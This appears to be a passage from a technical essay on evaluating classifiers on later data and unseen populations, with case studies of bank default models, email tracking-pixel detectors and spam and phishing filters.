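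The results behind the average differ widely between lenders. The narrow model did better in seven of eight out-of-time comparisons at bank B and all eight at bank E, while the full model did better in seven at bank C and six at bank D. Many of the gaps were small. In four comparisons the two models did not differ significantly, and without those the in-sample choice was right in 24 of 44, nearly the same rate as with them included. A few gaps were large, especially for bank C's narrow models of September 2014 and March 2015. Those models' correlation had already fallen by more than 40% from the training loans to the held-out ones, a clear sign of overfitting.

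These are tests across time only. Yoshida and colleagues tested both models on lenders whose loans were in each model's training data, so the results do not show how either would perform for a bank outside the data. The full model might have a larger advantage there, since it was trained on loans from more kinds of lender, but checking this would require an out-of-universe test.

Models sometimes keep their ranking on later data. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) compares a model that represents credit behaviour as smooth curves with standard logistic regression and with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. All three had somewhat lower AUCs on later data, but their order stayed the same. The new model's AUC was 0.0078 higher than that of logistic regression, a small but statistically significant margin. All three models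 were developed on the same data, whereas the models in the Brazilian pairs differed in how much data they had and whose data it was. This may partly explain why the Brazilian rankings were less stable, since a narrow model has fewer loans and can overfit more easily.

### What the population stability index can detect

A lender has to choose a model before anyone knows which of the new loans will default. It does have the new borrowers' details, so it can score them and compare the scores with those from the training period. The usual measure for this is the population stability index (PSI). In its common form, an analyst divides the scores into bands and calculates

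PSI = Σ (bᵢ − aᵢ) ln(bᵢ / aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the share of training-period borrowers in band i and bᵢ is the share of later borrowers. Suppose 20% of borrowers were in the low-risk band, 60% in the middle and 20% in the high-risk band, and the shares are now 40%, 50% and 10%. The three terms are 0.139, 0.018 and 0.069, so the PSI is 0.226. By a rule of thumb that Yoshida and colleagues quote, a value below 0.1 indicates a stable population, a value above 0.1 a possible change, and one above 0.25 a significant change.

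Yoshida and colleagues used a continuous version that treats the scores as normally distributed. With means μ and variances σ² for the training period (A) and the later one (B), it is

PSI = ½ (1/σ²_A + 1/σ²_B)(μ_A − μ_B)² + (σ²_A − σ²_B)² / (2σ²_A σ²_B)

The first part grows when the average score moves, and the second when the scores become more or less spread out.

Neither version uses the labels, so a stable index cannot guarantee stable accuracy. In the earlier example, the three bands held 20%, 60% and 20% of borrowers. If 1%, 3% and 10% of the borrowers in these bands defaulted in the training period, the AUC from the bands alone is 0.69. If the shares are the same a year later but 4% default in every band, PSI is zero and the overall default rate is still 4%, yet the AUC has fallen to 0.50. PSI can detect a change in P(x) that affects the scores, but it misses a change in P(y|x) when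 the distribution of scores stays the same.

A high PSI can also be a false alarm. The narrow model for bank E in March 2016 had a PSI above 0.25 because its average prediction had shifted, but its predictions still correlated more strongly with later defaults than the full model's did. Adding the same amount to every borrower's score raises the PSI but leaves the ranking unchanged.

In the Brazilian data, the index was more useful for avoiding bad mistakes than for choosing the best model. Only three models had a PSI above 0.25: the one for bank E and the two overfitted models for bank C, whose predictions had become much more spread out on the later loans. Excluding models above 0.25 raised the number of correct in-sample choices from 26 to 27, and a limit of 0.1 raised it to 28. When choices were based on held-out loans, the 0.1 limit left the number at 30 but gave the smallest average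 loss of correlation from wrong choices among the simple selection rules that Yoshida and colleagues compared.

### Predicting which model will win

Yoshida and colleagues also tried three ways to predict the later winner from the new borrowers' scores. All three start from the definition of correlation. If Y is default and P is a model's prediction, then

correlation(Y, P) = Cov(Y, P) / (σ_Y × σ_P)

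The spread of actual defaults, σ_Y, is the same for both models, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The lender can calculate the spread of the predictions, σ_P, as soon as it has scored the new loans. It only has to estimate the covariance, which measures how far defaults and predictions move together.

The "similar shrinkage" method assumes that each model will be as overfitted next year as it is on held-out loans today. It fits a line to actual defaults against predictions on those loans. The slope β is 1 if the predictions are on the right scale and less than 1 if they are too extreme. The method then picks the model with the larger β × σ_P, where σ_P is the standard deviation of the model's predictions on the new loans. It was right in 26 of 48 cases, no better than the in-sample choice, because the slopes did not stay constant.

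The simulation method averages the two models' predictions for each new loan and treats the average as the true probability of default. It then draws a random outcome for every loan and calculates the correlation between each model's predictions and the simulated outcomes. After 1,000 rounds, the lender chooses the model that did better in most of them.

Some algebra shows what this amounts to. If r is the correlation between the two models' predictions, the expected difference between their correlations with default is approximately

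(1 − r)(σ₁ − σ₂) / (2σ_Y)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the two sets of predictions. As long as the averaged predictions lie between 0 and 1, the simulation therefore tends to favour the model with the more spread-out predictions. That is sensible if the spread comes from telling good borrowers from bad, and a mistake if it comes from fitting noise.

The Bayesian method divides scores into ranges and assumes that each range will keep its old default rate. It uses the number of new loans in each range to estimate the average score of future defaulters, then uses that average to estimate the covariance.

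| Method of choosing | Correct choices out of 48 | Average loss of correlation when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loans, excluding models with PSI above 0.1 | 30 (62.5%) | 0.0137 |
| Similar shrinkage | 26 (54.2%) | 0.0225 |
| Simulation | 34 (70.8%) | 0.0160 |
| Bayesian | 32 (66.7%) | 0.0119 |

The simulation picked the winner most often, while the Bayesian method lost less when it was wrong. The differences at the top of the table are small for 48 comparisons, which are not independent because the six from each month share the same full model and economic conditions. The data also come from one country and four years of lending. This evidence is too weak to prefer the simulation to the Bayesian method, though both did better than trusting the in-sample result.

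Yoshida and colleagues also report that using the best method for each bank would have given 38 correct choices out of 48, or 79.2%. They chose those methods using the same 48 outcomes, so this figure has the same flaw as a threshold chosen on the test set. A fair test would choose each bank's method using the early dates and apply it to the later ones.

They advise a lender to build both models, or just the narrow one if it can afford only one. The out-of-time results clearly support choosing the narrow model for banks B and E, but support the opposite choice for C and D.

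### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three US federal banking agencies issued revised guidance on how banks should manage the risk that their models are wrong or misused. In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), the agencies write that testing "may include" out-of-sample and out-of-time testing, comparisons of alternative methods, and checks on data quality. How rigorous the tests should be depends on the model's complexity and its importance to the bank.

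The agencies do not mention tests on unseen borrowers or firms. They come closest when they advise additional analysis for a model extended beyond its original use, and when they ask banks that buy a model to understand the data behind it and monitor its results. A bank that buys a model trained on other lenders' customers would learn more from an out-of-universe test before using the model, since monitoring reveals a problem only after the bank has made the loans.

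The guidance is not binding. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers traditional statistical models, including most default models, and all AI except generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy). The agencies excluded those two because they consider them new and quickly changing.

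## Email tracking images: testing on unseen companies and later months

Many newsletters contain tracking images, which let the sender see when a particular person opened the message. The email holds only the image's web address, which includes a different code for each recipient. When the recipient opens the email, the mail program requests the image from that address, and the server records the time, the type of device and the recipient's IP address, which gives a rough location. The sender uses the code to match each request to a person.

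A recipient can prevent this by blocking all external images, and Privacy International's *A guide to blocking email tracking pixels* explains how to do so in Gmail and Apple Mail. But that also removes product photos and logos, and can spoil the layout. A selective blocker, which would remove only the tracking images, needs a classifier. The classifier has to rely on the email's code, which contains the image's address, its position and sometimes its size, because downloading the picture to examine it would inform the sender.

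Haupt and colleagues built a classifier for email tracking images from newsletters sent between 2015 and 2017, and tested it on companies and months missing from the training data. Unseen senders are normal for this application because people who install a blocker will get mail from many companies whose newsletters its developers never collected.

### Labels from two mailboxes

People cannot reliably label these images by eye. One tracking image in the study is an ordinary-looking PNG file with no stated size. Another image has a random-looking name and measures only 8 by 6 pixels, but does no tracking.

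Haupt and colleagues opened Gmail accounts for two invented recipients and signed both up for the same newsletters. They compared the images in the two copies of every email, labelling an image as content if its URL was the same in both copies and as tracking if the URLs differed. They never downloaded the images, in case senders changed their emails in response to what a recipient seemed to read.

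The method labels hundreds of thousands of images without human judgement, but it treats every difference between image addresses as tracking. If a sender adds a random number to each address to stop mail programs from reusing an old copy of a picture, the method wrongly labels that picture as tracking. An image whose address contains only a campaign code, the same for everyone, counts as content even though it lets the sender count total openings. Haupt and colleagues excluded such images from their definition because they don't identify anyone.

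The 300 companies were the 100 largest by revenue in each of Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Over 20 months, 30,756 emails arrived in both accounts. About 21,500 of them contained external images (794,519 images in total), and 16,410 contained at least one tracking image. The share of emails with tracking was 95% for German companies, 69% for American ones and 20% for British ones, many of which sent plain text. Consumer newsletters nearly always had tracking, while those from industrial producers had it less often. Because senders differ so much, the result of a test on unseen companies can depend heavily on which companies the tester withholds.

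### Features that carry over to other senders

Haupt and colleagues expected senders to react to a blocker much as spammers react to spam filters. They wanted features that a sender could not easily change and that would also work for companies outside their data, which ruled out some of the most obvious clues.

One clue was the server that hosts the image. About a third of the servers in the data hosted only tracking images and more than half hosted none, so a list of servers would have worked well for these companies. But it would be little help with a company that uses other servers, and it could go out of date even for the companies it covers. Words in the address such as "open", "track" and "uid" are also strong clues, but programmers use them for convenience and can easily rename them.

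Image size was a weaker clue than earlier descriptions of tracking images as single pixels suggested. Only 35% of the tracking images in the study had an area of one square pixel, and 38% were larger than 100 square pixels. Senders can also state a false size, as website trackers already do, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking. Haupt and colleagues kept only one size feature, the share of smaller images in the same email.

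Most of the remaining features describe traces of the recipient's code, which a sender needs to identify readers. A long random code makes the address longer, adds capital letters, and contains letters such as b and w more often than names chosen by people do. Many addresses also contain a question mark, which separates the name of a file or program from the values passed to it. Other features compare an image with the rest of the email. For example, an address with seven folders stands out if the addresses of all the other images have three. Others check whether the image comes from the sender's own domain, or whether part of its address also appears in the email's unsubscribe link.

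All the models relied heavily on the question mark. Haupt and colleagues argue that avoiding it would require costly changes to a tracking system. But they list 14 tracking services with their typical addresses, and four of these (Artegic, Adestra, Criteo and Optivo) use no question mark, because they put the code in a folder or file name. A company could avoid the question mark by switching to one of these services. The classifier would then depend on its other features, some of which would still respond to the code.

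The choice of features may also have leaked a little information about the test companies. Haupt and colleagues ran a preliminary model on a subset of the data to find the four most useful letters (b, f, m and w). If that subset included companies they later withheld, those companies influenced the choice of features. The effect is probably small, since these are four of several dozen features.

### How the study divides senders and months

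The training period ran from June to October 2015 and contained 215,565 images from 5,478 emails.

| Test | Companies | Period | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-sample | In the training data | June–October 2015 | A random 10% (548 emails) |
| Out-of-universe | 30 withheld companies | June–October 2015 | All from those companies |
| Out-of-time | In the training data | November 2015–January 2017 | Five sets of three months each |
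| Out-of-universe-and-time | Withheld companies | After October 2015 | All from those companies |

Haupt and colleagues repeated the random choice of emails and of companies ten times. They identified each company by its sender domain.

Tracking images made up 8.1% of the images in the training period, and each email contained between 0 and 57 of them. Training on all of them could have skewed the model toward the few companies that use dozens per email. Haupt and colleagues therefore trained on at most two tracking and two content images from each email, which also made the two classes about equal.

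They compared four learning methods. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, while a neural network can also represent combinations of them. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each meant to correct the errors of those before it. Two simple benchmarks needed no training: a blacklist of known tracking services, and a fixed rule that flagged images with a tiny or missing size and a file format unusual for pictures.

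### AUC on unseen companies

The table gives the average AUC over the ten draws.

| Method | Out-of-sample | Out-of-universe | Out-of-universe-and-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklist | 0.596 | 0.673 | 0.637 |
| Fixed rule | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.938 |
| Logistic regression | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| Neural network | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.981 |
| Random forest | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

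The random forest did best in every column, though its lead over gradient boosting and the neural network was not statistically significant. Its AUC fell by 0.003 on unseen companies and by another 0.003 when the emails were also later. The neural network's AUC fell by 0.006 and then by 0.013, so the later period reduced it more than the change of companies.

Three methods had an AUC of 1.000 on the random split, so it could not have revealed these differences. The blacklist scored higher on unseen companies than on known ones, which Haupt and colleagues attribute to chance. It does well only when the companies drawn happen to include clients of the services it lists.

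Haupt and colleagues conclude from these figures that near-perfect classification is possible even for unknown companies in later months. The forest ranked the images nearly perfectly, but a blocker also needs a threshold to decide which images to remove.

### A threshold that missed its target

Haupt and colleagues assumed that many users would rather lose a picture than let a tracker through. For each method, they looked for the threshold that blocked the fewest content images while catching at least 99.99% of tracking images in the training data. They then applied that threshold to images from unseen companies in the later period. The table shows the sensitivity in each of the ten draws, followed by the mean sensitivity and mean specificity, all in per cent.

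| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklist | 3 | 19 | 35 | 23 | 47 | 28 | 15 | 29 | 41 | 51 | 29 | 98 |
| Fixed rule | 100 | 81 | 96 | 96 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 95 | 91 | 98 | 94 | 94 |
| Logistic regression | 100 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 93 | 99 | 90 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 72 |
| Neural network | 100 | 98 | 78 | 82 | 98 | 73 | 30 | 97 | 79 | 97 | 83 | 98 |
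| Random forest | 100 | 99 | 82 | 81 | 99 | 86 | 77 | 96 | 100 | 99 | 92 | 98 |
| Gradient boosting | 100 | 100 | 86 | 85 | 84 | 88 | 80 | 96 | 100 | 99 | 92 | 97 |

The random forest was supposed to miss one tracking image in 10,000 but missed about one in 12. In one draw, the neural network missed 70% of the tracking images, even though its average AUC was 0.981.

The fixed rule had an AUC of 0.938, against 0.994 for the forest. Because the rule produces only yes-or-no outputs, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, or about 94%. At the chosen threshold, the forest's sensitivity and specificity average just under 95%, so most of its advantage in AUC did not lead to better decisions.

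The forest caught at least 96% of the tracking images in six draws and between 77% and 86% in the other four, so its mean of 92% doesn't describe any particular draw. The mean is also uncertain because there were only ten draws. Gradient boosting and the neural network also did badly in those four draws (3, 4, 6 and 7), so the choice of companies mattered at least as much as the choice among these three methods. The fixed rule, however, caught 96% in all four, which means that most of the tracking images in those draws had the conventional tiny or missing size and unusual format. A classifier that used these features might have caught them, so designing the classifier to resist future evasion may have made it miss more tracking images in the mail of 2015 to 2017.

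A single company can also distort these percentages, because sensitivity is calculated per image and one email can contain dozens of tracking images. The neural network's 30% sensitivity might reflect one or two companies with many images of a kind it missed. Reporting sensitivity for each withheld company would show whether this happened.

*E-Mail Tracking* (Bender, Fabian and colleagues, 2016), an earlier paper by the same group, reported an accuracy of 99.99% for a neural network tested on randomly held-out data. In the later study, the network's 83% sensitivity and 98% specificity correspond to an accuracy of about 97% when 8.1% of images are tracking images. That is about 300 errors per 10,000 images instead of one. The two networks used different features, so the harder test explains only part of the gap.

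### How many of the blocked images are trackers

Sensitivity and specificity leave out how many more content images there are than tracking images. At the 8.1% base rate of the training period, the random forest's precision is

(0.92 × 0.081) / (0.92 × 0.081 + 0.02 × 0.919) = 0.80

About one in five blocked images would be ordinary content. This figure is sensitive to rounding, because content images are so common that a small drop in specificity adds many false alarms. With the unrounded means from the ten draws, including a specificity of 97.5% rather than 98%, precision is 76%, so about one in four blocked images would be ordinary content.

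With 98% sensitivity and 72% specificity, logistic regression has a precision of only 24%, so three in four blocked images would be content. Emails in the training period had an average of 39 images, about 3 of them tracking images. In such an email, logistic regression would wrongly remove about ten content images and the forest about one. Haupt and colleagues suggest logistic regression for users with a strong preference for privacy, but with that many images missing, some of those users might as well block all images.

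The forest's precision also varies between draws. In the first draw, it caught every tracking image but wrongly blocked 10% of the content, which gives a precision of 47% at the same base rate. In the seventh, it blocked almost no content but missed 23% of the tracking images. The same procedure for setting the threshold was too strict for some companies and too lenient for others.

A blocker has to catch every tracking image in an email, because a single one is enough to reveal that the recipient opened it. If an email has three images and the blocker catches each with a probability of 92%, it would catch all three 78% of the time if its errors were independent. They probably aren't, because images in the same email often come from the same supplier. If the blocker always caught either all three or none, it would catch all three 92% of the time. The share of such emails that it fully protects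 is therefore probably between 78% and 92%.

### Why the threshold failed when the ranking did not

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but the errors a blocker makes at a fixed threshold also depend on their size. Suppose that the tracking images in training score between 0.90 and 1.00 and the content images between 0 and 0.10, so a threshold of 0.90 makes no errors. If a new company's tracking images score between 0.50 and 0.80 and its content images between 0 and 0.30, the AUC is still 1 because the order is still perfect, but the blocker misses every tracking image at that threshold.

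Flexible models are especially prone to this because they fit individual training examples. Haupt and colleagues point out that the forest separated the training images almost perfectly, which allowed a threshold that was too high for unfamiliar mail. Each tree in a forest trains on a sample drawn with replacement, which contains about 63% of the training images, and a fully grown tree normally classifies those images correctly. If all the trees score the training images, every tracking image among them therefore gets a score of at least about 0.63, even if the trees have learned nothing that applies to other images, whereas a tracking image from a new company has no such minimum.

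The 99.99% target made matters worse because it allowed the classifier to miss only one tracking image, whether out of about 17,500 in the training period or fewer than 11,000 in the balanced training sample. The threshold therefore depended on the one or two tracking images with the lowest scores, which may have been mislabelled or very unusual. Logistic regression can't fit individual images as closely as a forest can, so it gave some training trackers low scores, which pushed the threshold down. That probably explains why it had high sensitivity on new companies and blocked so much content.

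A lower threshold would have raised the forest's sensitivity, but its AUC of 0.994 is not enough to work out how many content images would then be blocked. One minus the AUC, here 0.006, is the share of pairs of one tracking image and one content image in which the content image scores higher. If catching 99% of tracking images requires blocking a share f of content images, the other 1% of tracking images score below all of the blocked content, so at least 0.01 × f of all pairs are in the wrong order. Since 0.01 × f cannot exceed 0.006, f is at most 0.6, and the blocker might have to remove anywhere from almost no content images to 60% of them.

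Two medical studies from 2026 separate the possible causes more clearly. Zheng and Chen (2026), in *High AUROC can mask decision failure in sepsis transcriptomic classifiers*, trained a logistic regression to tell patients with sepsis from healthy people by the activity of genes in their blood. On three other groups of people, the AUC was at least 0.999. But with the usual scaling of the inputs, every score fell below the threshold of 0.5, so the classifier flagged nobody. Replacing each gene's value with its rank among the genes in the same sample raised the average of sensitivity and specificity from 0.50 to between 0.95 and 1.00. Recalibrating the scores on the original group did not help.

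Comparing an image with the others in its email is a similar method, since both measure a value against its immediate surroundings. But such relative features don't guarantee success, since Haupt and colleagues used many of them and their threshold still failed.

Sheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ORDER-DR*, trained a model to find diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They set one threshold, aiming for at least 99% sensitivity, on images the model had not trained on. Sensitivity was 98.7% on held-out images from the same collection but fell to 67.9% on a different collection. The AUC also fell, from 0.976 to 0.861, so a new threshold alone could not restore the original performance. Using separate images to set the threshold prevented the kind of overfitting that affected the email forest's threshold, but those images came from the same source as the training images, so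 they did not reveal the drop on the other collection.

The email blocker's threshold should therefore come from companies that the model has not trained on. With 270 companies left after each draw, the developers could withhold 30 at a time in nine rotations, score each company with a model trained without it, and choose the threshold from those scores. They could also check the sensitivity in the worst rotation. They could use the same rotations to choose the settings. Haupt and colleagues chose theirs by five-fold cross-validation on the training set, possibly with emails from the same company in different folds.

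### Fifteen months on familiar companies

To find out how often a blocker needs retraining, Haupt and colleagues measured the sensitivity of the random forest and logistic regression over the five later quarters. The forest's sensitivity showed no trend, and that of logistic regression declined slightly after nine months. Both stayed within about one percentage point of their starting level. They conclude that a classifier keeps its performance for at least nine months.

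That result covers only companies in the training data. A large company may keep the same newsletter software for years, so its later mail may differ little from the mail used in training. The results for unseen companies combine all the later months into one figure, so the average could hide a decline towards the end of the period.

Haupt and colleagues used familiar companies for the quarterly analysis so that each quarter would have enough data, but testing on unseen companies each quarter also looks feasible. At the rate of the training period, 30 companies would send about 330 emails with images per quarter, containing roughly 13,000 images. Ten random draws of 30 would cover about 195 of the 300 companies. Quarterly results for those companies would have been noisier, but they would have shown how a blocker's performance changes over time on mail from unseen companies, where it is most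 needed.

The study also gives mixed evidence on whether tracking itself changed. The fixed rule cannot overfit, but its AUC on unseen companies fell from 0.953 in the training period to 0.938 later. Haupt and colleagues take this decline as a hint that tracking practices had changed, but in their conclusion they infer from the main models' stable results that practices had not changed. The decline and the stable results are compatible if senders changed image sizes and file formats, which the fixed rule depends on, but kept the structure of the addresses much the same. That would support the decision to leave out size.

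### Different companies with the same tracking supplier

The tracking systems of withheld companies may not be entirely unknown to the classifier, although Haupt and colleagues describe them that way. Their list of tracking services includes Mailchimp, which uses the same address structure for all its clients, so a withheld client's tracking images are familiar if another client is in the training data.

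Splitting by company is still right for estimating how the blocker would do on the next company, because that company may well use one of the same suppliers. But it overestimates how well the blocker would do if a new supplier entered the market or an existing one redesigned its addresses. To test for that, the developers could withhold from training every email with images from one supplier, whichever company sent it, and repeat this for each large supplier. For images that companies host themselves, they would still split by company.

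The results also come only from newsletters of very large companies. Private messages, spam and phishing emails contain different images and probably a different share of tracking images, so the ranking and the precision could change. Haupt and colleagues name this as a limitation. Newsletters suited their labelling method, which compares two copies of the same email, because one person can easily subscribe twice. A private message normally goes to only one mailbox.

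### Changes in tracking and in mail programs since 2017

The same group, Fabian, Bender and colleagues (2021), later put the approach into practice in *Enterprise-grade protection against e-mail tracking*. They built a mail server that uses machine learning to identify tracking images and replaces them with images containing a warning. Detection remained a research problem, and Cernera, Imperati and colleagues (2025) studied its difficulties in *Hard to See, Harder to Block*.

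Other developers rely on lists, which can be updated constantly to handle temporal drift instead of depending on durable features. The mail provider Proton blocks email trackers by default. It removes tracking codes from links using its own list and continuously updated open-source lists, according to Proton's *Enhanced tracking protection*. The blacklist in the 2018 study caught only 29% of tracking images, but it was a static list of a few services, so this result is weak evidence of how well a maintained list would work.

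A classifier that scores only image tags cannot detect some newer tracking methods, however well it does on new companies. *Cascading Spy Sheets* (2025) examines fingerprinting that uses only the style code controlling an email's fonts and layout. Fingerprinting identifies people by the particular features of their device and software. CISPA, the German research centre behind the work, reports that 18 of the 21 mail programs in the study were vulnerable to at least one technique.

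Mail programs have also changed what a tracking image reveals. Haupt and colleagues wrote that mail programs did not download images until the recipient opened the email. In June 2021, Apple announced Mail Privacy Protection for iOS 15. It was off by default, but Apple would highlight the option when people upgraded, according to MacRumors' *Apple Putting a Stop to Email Tracking Pixels With Mail Privacy Protection* (2021). When it is on, the mail program downloads images in the background whether or not the recipient reads the email, and sends the requests through two relays that hide the IP address, as described in Apple's *Mail Privacy Protection & Privacy*.

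The basic idea was older. *SoK* (2018), a survey of email security, describes mail servers that fetch and store all of an email's images on arrival, as part of a patchwork of protections. Haupt and colleagues also suggested such a server as a defence against tracking through content images. Their classifier would reduce the number of images the server needed to store.

A sender can no longer use a tracking image to tell when someone with Apple's protection opened a message. The image is still in the email, and the two-mailbox method would still label it as tracking. A classifier's sensitivity could stay the same while blocking becomes less useful, and no test against those labels would detect that loss of usefulness.

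Legal guidance may also change what senders put in their emails. The *Recommendation on tracking pixels in emails* (2026) from CNIL, France's data protection authority, sets out when senders need the recipient's consent. They need it to improve a campaign by measuring openings, or to build profiles for advertising elsewhere. They may not need it if they only want to stop emailing inactive subscribers or to secure a login, provided the recipient requested the email or the related service. An image's address does not reveal its purpose, so a classifier of this kind cannot separate images that require consent from those that don't.

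The guidance also makes new labels harder to collect. A company that follows it may send tracking images only to people who agreed to them. If one test account agreed and the other refused, the two copies of a newsletter could contain different numbers of images, and comparing them position by position would give wrong labels. Anyone repeating the study with French newsletters would need to make the same consent choice on both accounts and record it.

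## Spam and phishing filters: testing in order of arrival and on other mail collections

Many spam filters keep learning while in use, unlike the classifiers for tracking images, which stopped learning when their training period ended. When a user moves a missed advertisement into the spam folder, or moves an invoice out of it, the filter can train on that message with the corrected label. A fair test has to include these updates without giving the filter any label before a user would have supplied it.

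Spammers and phishers reword messages that filters block, so next year's mail depends partly on what filters catch this year. Tests on archived mail cannot reproduce this, because the spammers who wrote it were reacting to the filters in use at the time.

### Replaying mail in order of arrival

From 2005 to 2007, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organised by the US standards institute NIST, tested spam filters that were updated during the test. *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Virus Bulletin, 2006) describes the procedure. Test software passed messages to a filter one at a time. The filter classified each message as spam or "ham" (legitimate mail) and gave a score for how likely it was to be spam. The software then gave the filter the correct label before passing it the next message.

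The filter classifies each message before it can train on it, as in walk-forward testing with steps of one message. A filter that starts with no training makes many of its mistakes early, and these count too. According to NIST's proceedings for 2007, the rules barred filters from using the network, so they could not look up a sender's reputation as filters in use often do. Participants ran their filters on public mail themselves, but submitted the programs for tests on private mail, which they never saw and so could not tune their filters to.

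The organisers reported the share of ham that a filter flagged (h) and the share of spam that it missed (s). They also combined the two into a single error rate, m, by averaging on a logarithmic scale:

logit(m) = [logit(h) + logit(s)] / 2, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

In NIST's detailed results for 2007, one filter from the University of Waterloo flagged 147 of 25,220 ham messages as spam (0.58%) and missed 42 of 50,199 spam messages (0.08%), which gives an m of 0.22%. Halving the odds of either error lowers m by the same amount, though most users would mind losing an invoice more than seeing an extra advertisement.

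The main measure was 1 − AUC, the percentage of spam–ham pairs that a filter's scores put in the wrong order. For the Waterloo filter this was 0.0086%, or fewer than one pair in 10,000.

### Late labels, few labels and other people's mail

*The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) points out that immediate labels are unrealistic, since real users report only some errors, and report them late. The 2006 track therefore added a version in which labels arrived in batches, after random delays averaging 500 to 1,000 messages. For OSBF-Lua, one of the best filters, the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 0.054% to 0.167% on the public English mail and from 0.036% to 0.065% on one person's private mail. A few other filters did slightly better on that private mail with the delay. Some of the increase in errors probably comes from the start of the test, when a filter has to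 classify a whole batch before it receives any labels.

In 2007 the organisers tried three other restrictions on 75,419 messages that one server received between April and July. In *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track*, Sculley and Wachman report the following results for one of their filters.

| Labels given to the filter | Number of labels | Spam–ham pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
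| All messages, immediately | 75,419 | 0.0103% |
| The first 10,000 messages only | 10,000 | 0.0225% |
| Messages to some of the recipients | 30,388 | 0.0858% |
| Messages that the filter asked about | At most 1,000 | 0.0144% |

Sculley and Wachman take the second row as evidence of some temporal drift. But the filter in that row also had far fewer labels, so its result could reflect drift, less training data, or both. The filter that asked for labels on messages it was unsure of did better with a tenth as many labels. When it was given labels for the first 1,000 messages instead, the figure was 0.11%. With 1,000 labels at random points, it was 2.95%, probably because an average of one label every 75 messages left the filter almost untrained for much of the test.

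The third row surprised them because the filter had three times as many labels as in the second row. They scored mail to people whose labels the filter received separately from mail to everyone else. The filter put 0.019% of pairs in the wrong order for the first group and 1.75% for the second. Adding the second group's labels did not worsen the first group's figure, which was then 0.018%.

The overall figure of 0.0858% hides most of this gap because few of the spam–ham pairs come from within the second group's mail. Such pairs can make up at most 4.9% of the total if both the overall figure and the second group's 1.75% are correct. The second group received about 45,000 messages, so at most about 1,400 of them can have been ham. That fits the server, which had many abandoned accounts and "honeypot" addresses published to attract spam. The 1.75% is therefore based on few legitimate messages.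 It is also a result for unseen recipients, who bring new legitimate senders with them but often receive the same spam campaigns as everyone else.

### Legitimate mail from one archive, phishing from another

Few people publish their private mail, so researchers often take legitimate messages from one archive and malicious ones from another. A classifier can then score well by recognising which archive a message came from.

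For the public English mail of 2006, the TREC organisers combined 12,910 legitimate messages found on the web with spam that mostly dated from May 2006. Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* describes how they tried to keep filters from separating the two by source or date. They rewrote the spam to look as if it had gone to the same recipients and servers at the same time as the legitimate mail. They then ran two spam filters on the combined mail and searched the filters' dictionaries for remaining clues to a message's source. They found and removed a handful, including wrong uses of daylight saving time and incorrect versions of server software. The 2007 collection avoided the problem because its legitimate mail and spam came from one server over the same three months.

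Many recent phishing studies test neither in order of arrival nor on other mail collections. Their legitimate mail often comes from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 and whose employees' mail became public during the investigations. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) combines 2,500 Enron emails with 2,500 phishing emails from 2015 to 2024 from the Nazario collection. A classifier can tell the two classes apart by any sign of when an email was written, such as the name of an online service that did not exist in 2001. Collections of phone apps can have the same fault if the malware is newer than the harmless apps.

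*Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP* (2026) gives direct evidence that classifiers use such clues. The words "enron", "houston" (the company's home city) and "vince" (presumably Vince Kaminski, one of the archive's most frequent senders) were among the strongest signs of legitimate mail. A phisher could add these words to seem legitimate, but they would not help a filter recognize honest mail from companies elsewhere.

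The possible size of the effect is easy to calculate when a study lists its sources. *PhishSigma++* (2026) uses 29,142 emails:

| Archive | Legitimate | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Enron | 11,419 | 0 |
| Phishing Pot | 0 | 7,893 |
| Nazario | 0 | 4,818 |
| SpamAssassin | 3,152 | 1,860 |

A rule that used only the source archive, and labeled everything from Enron and SpamAssassin legitimate, would be right for 27,282 emails, or 93.6%. The study scores its detectors by random cross-validation, so a detector can score well by recognizing the archive. A separate score for SpamAssassin is more informative because it is the only archive with both classes. The study finds that SpamAssassin's spam is harder to detect than the phishing from the other two archives.

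A test set kept out of training can still give misleading results if its legitimate and malicious mail come from different periods. *AURA* (Berjawi et al., 2026) keeps two collections for testing only. One combines Enron mail with Nazario phishing from 2015 to 2025, and the other combines it with spam from those years. A detector that had learned to tell old mail from new would do very well on both.

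### Training on some collections and testing on others

Merged collections are popular because they are large and varied. In *MeAJOR Corpus*, Mendes and Maia (2025) merged public sources into 135,894 samples and reported an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) of 98.34%. A tester can check how well such a score holds on unfamiliar mail by withholding each source from training in turn and testing on it.

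Hamid, Jha and Rahimi (2026), in *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications*, did this with six public collections. Their features measure how often an email uses words from 14 lists, each covering a theme such as urgency, trust or greed. They suspected that the results for three lists (technical discussion, sexual content and marketing) depended more on which collection an email came from than on its intent, so they trained one model with those three lists and one without.

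| Withheld collection | AUC, all 14 lists | AUC, 11 lists | Accuracy, 11 lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEAS_08 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 56% |
| Enron (with spam added) | 0.62 | 0.70 | 63% |
| Ling | 0.75 | 0.84 | 77% |
| SpamAssassin | 0.68 | 0.68 | 65% |
| Nazario | – | – | 29% |
| Nigerian Fraud | – | – | 77% |

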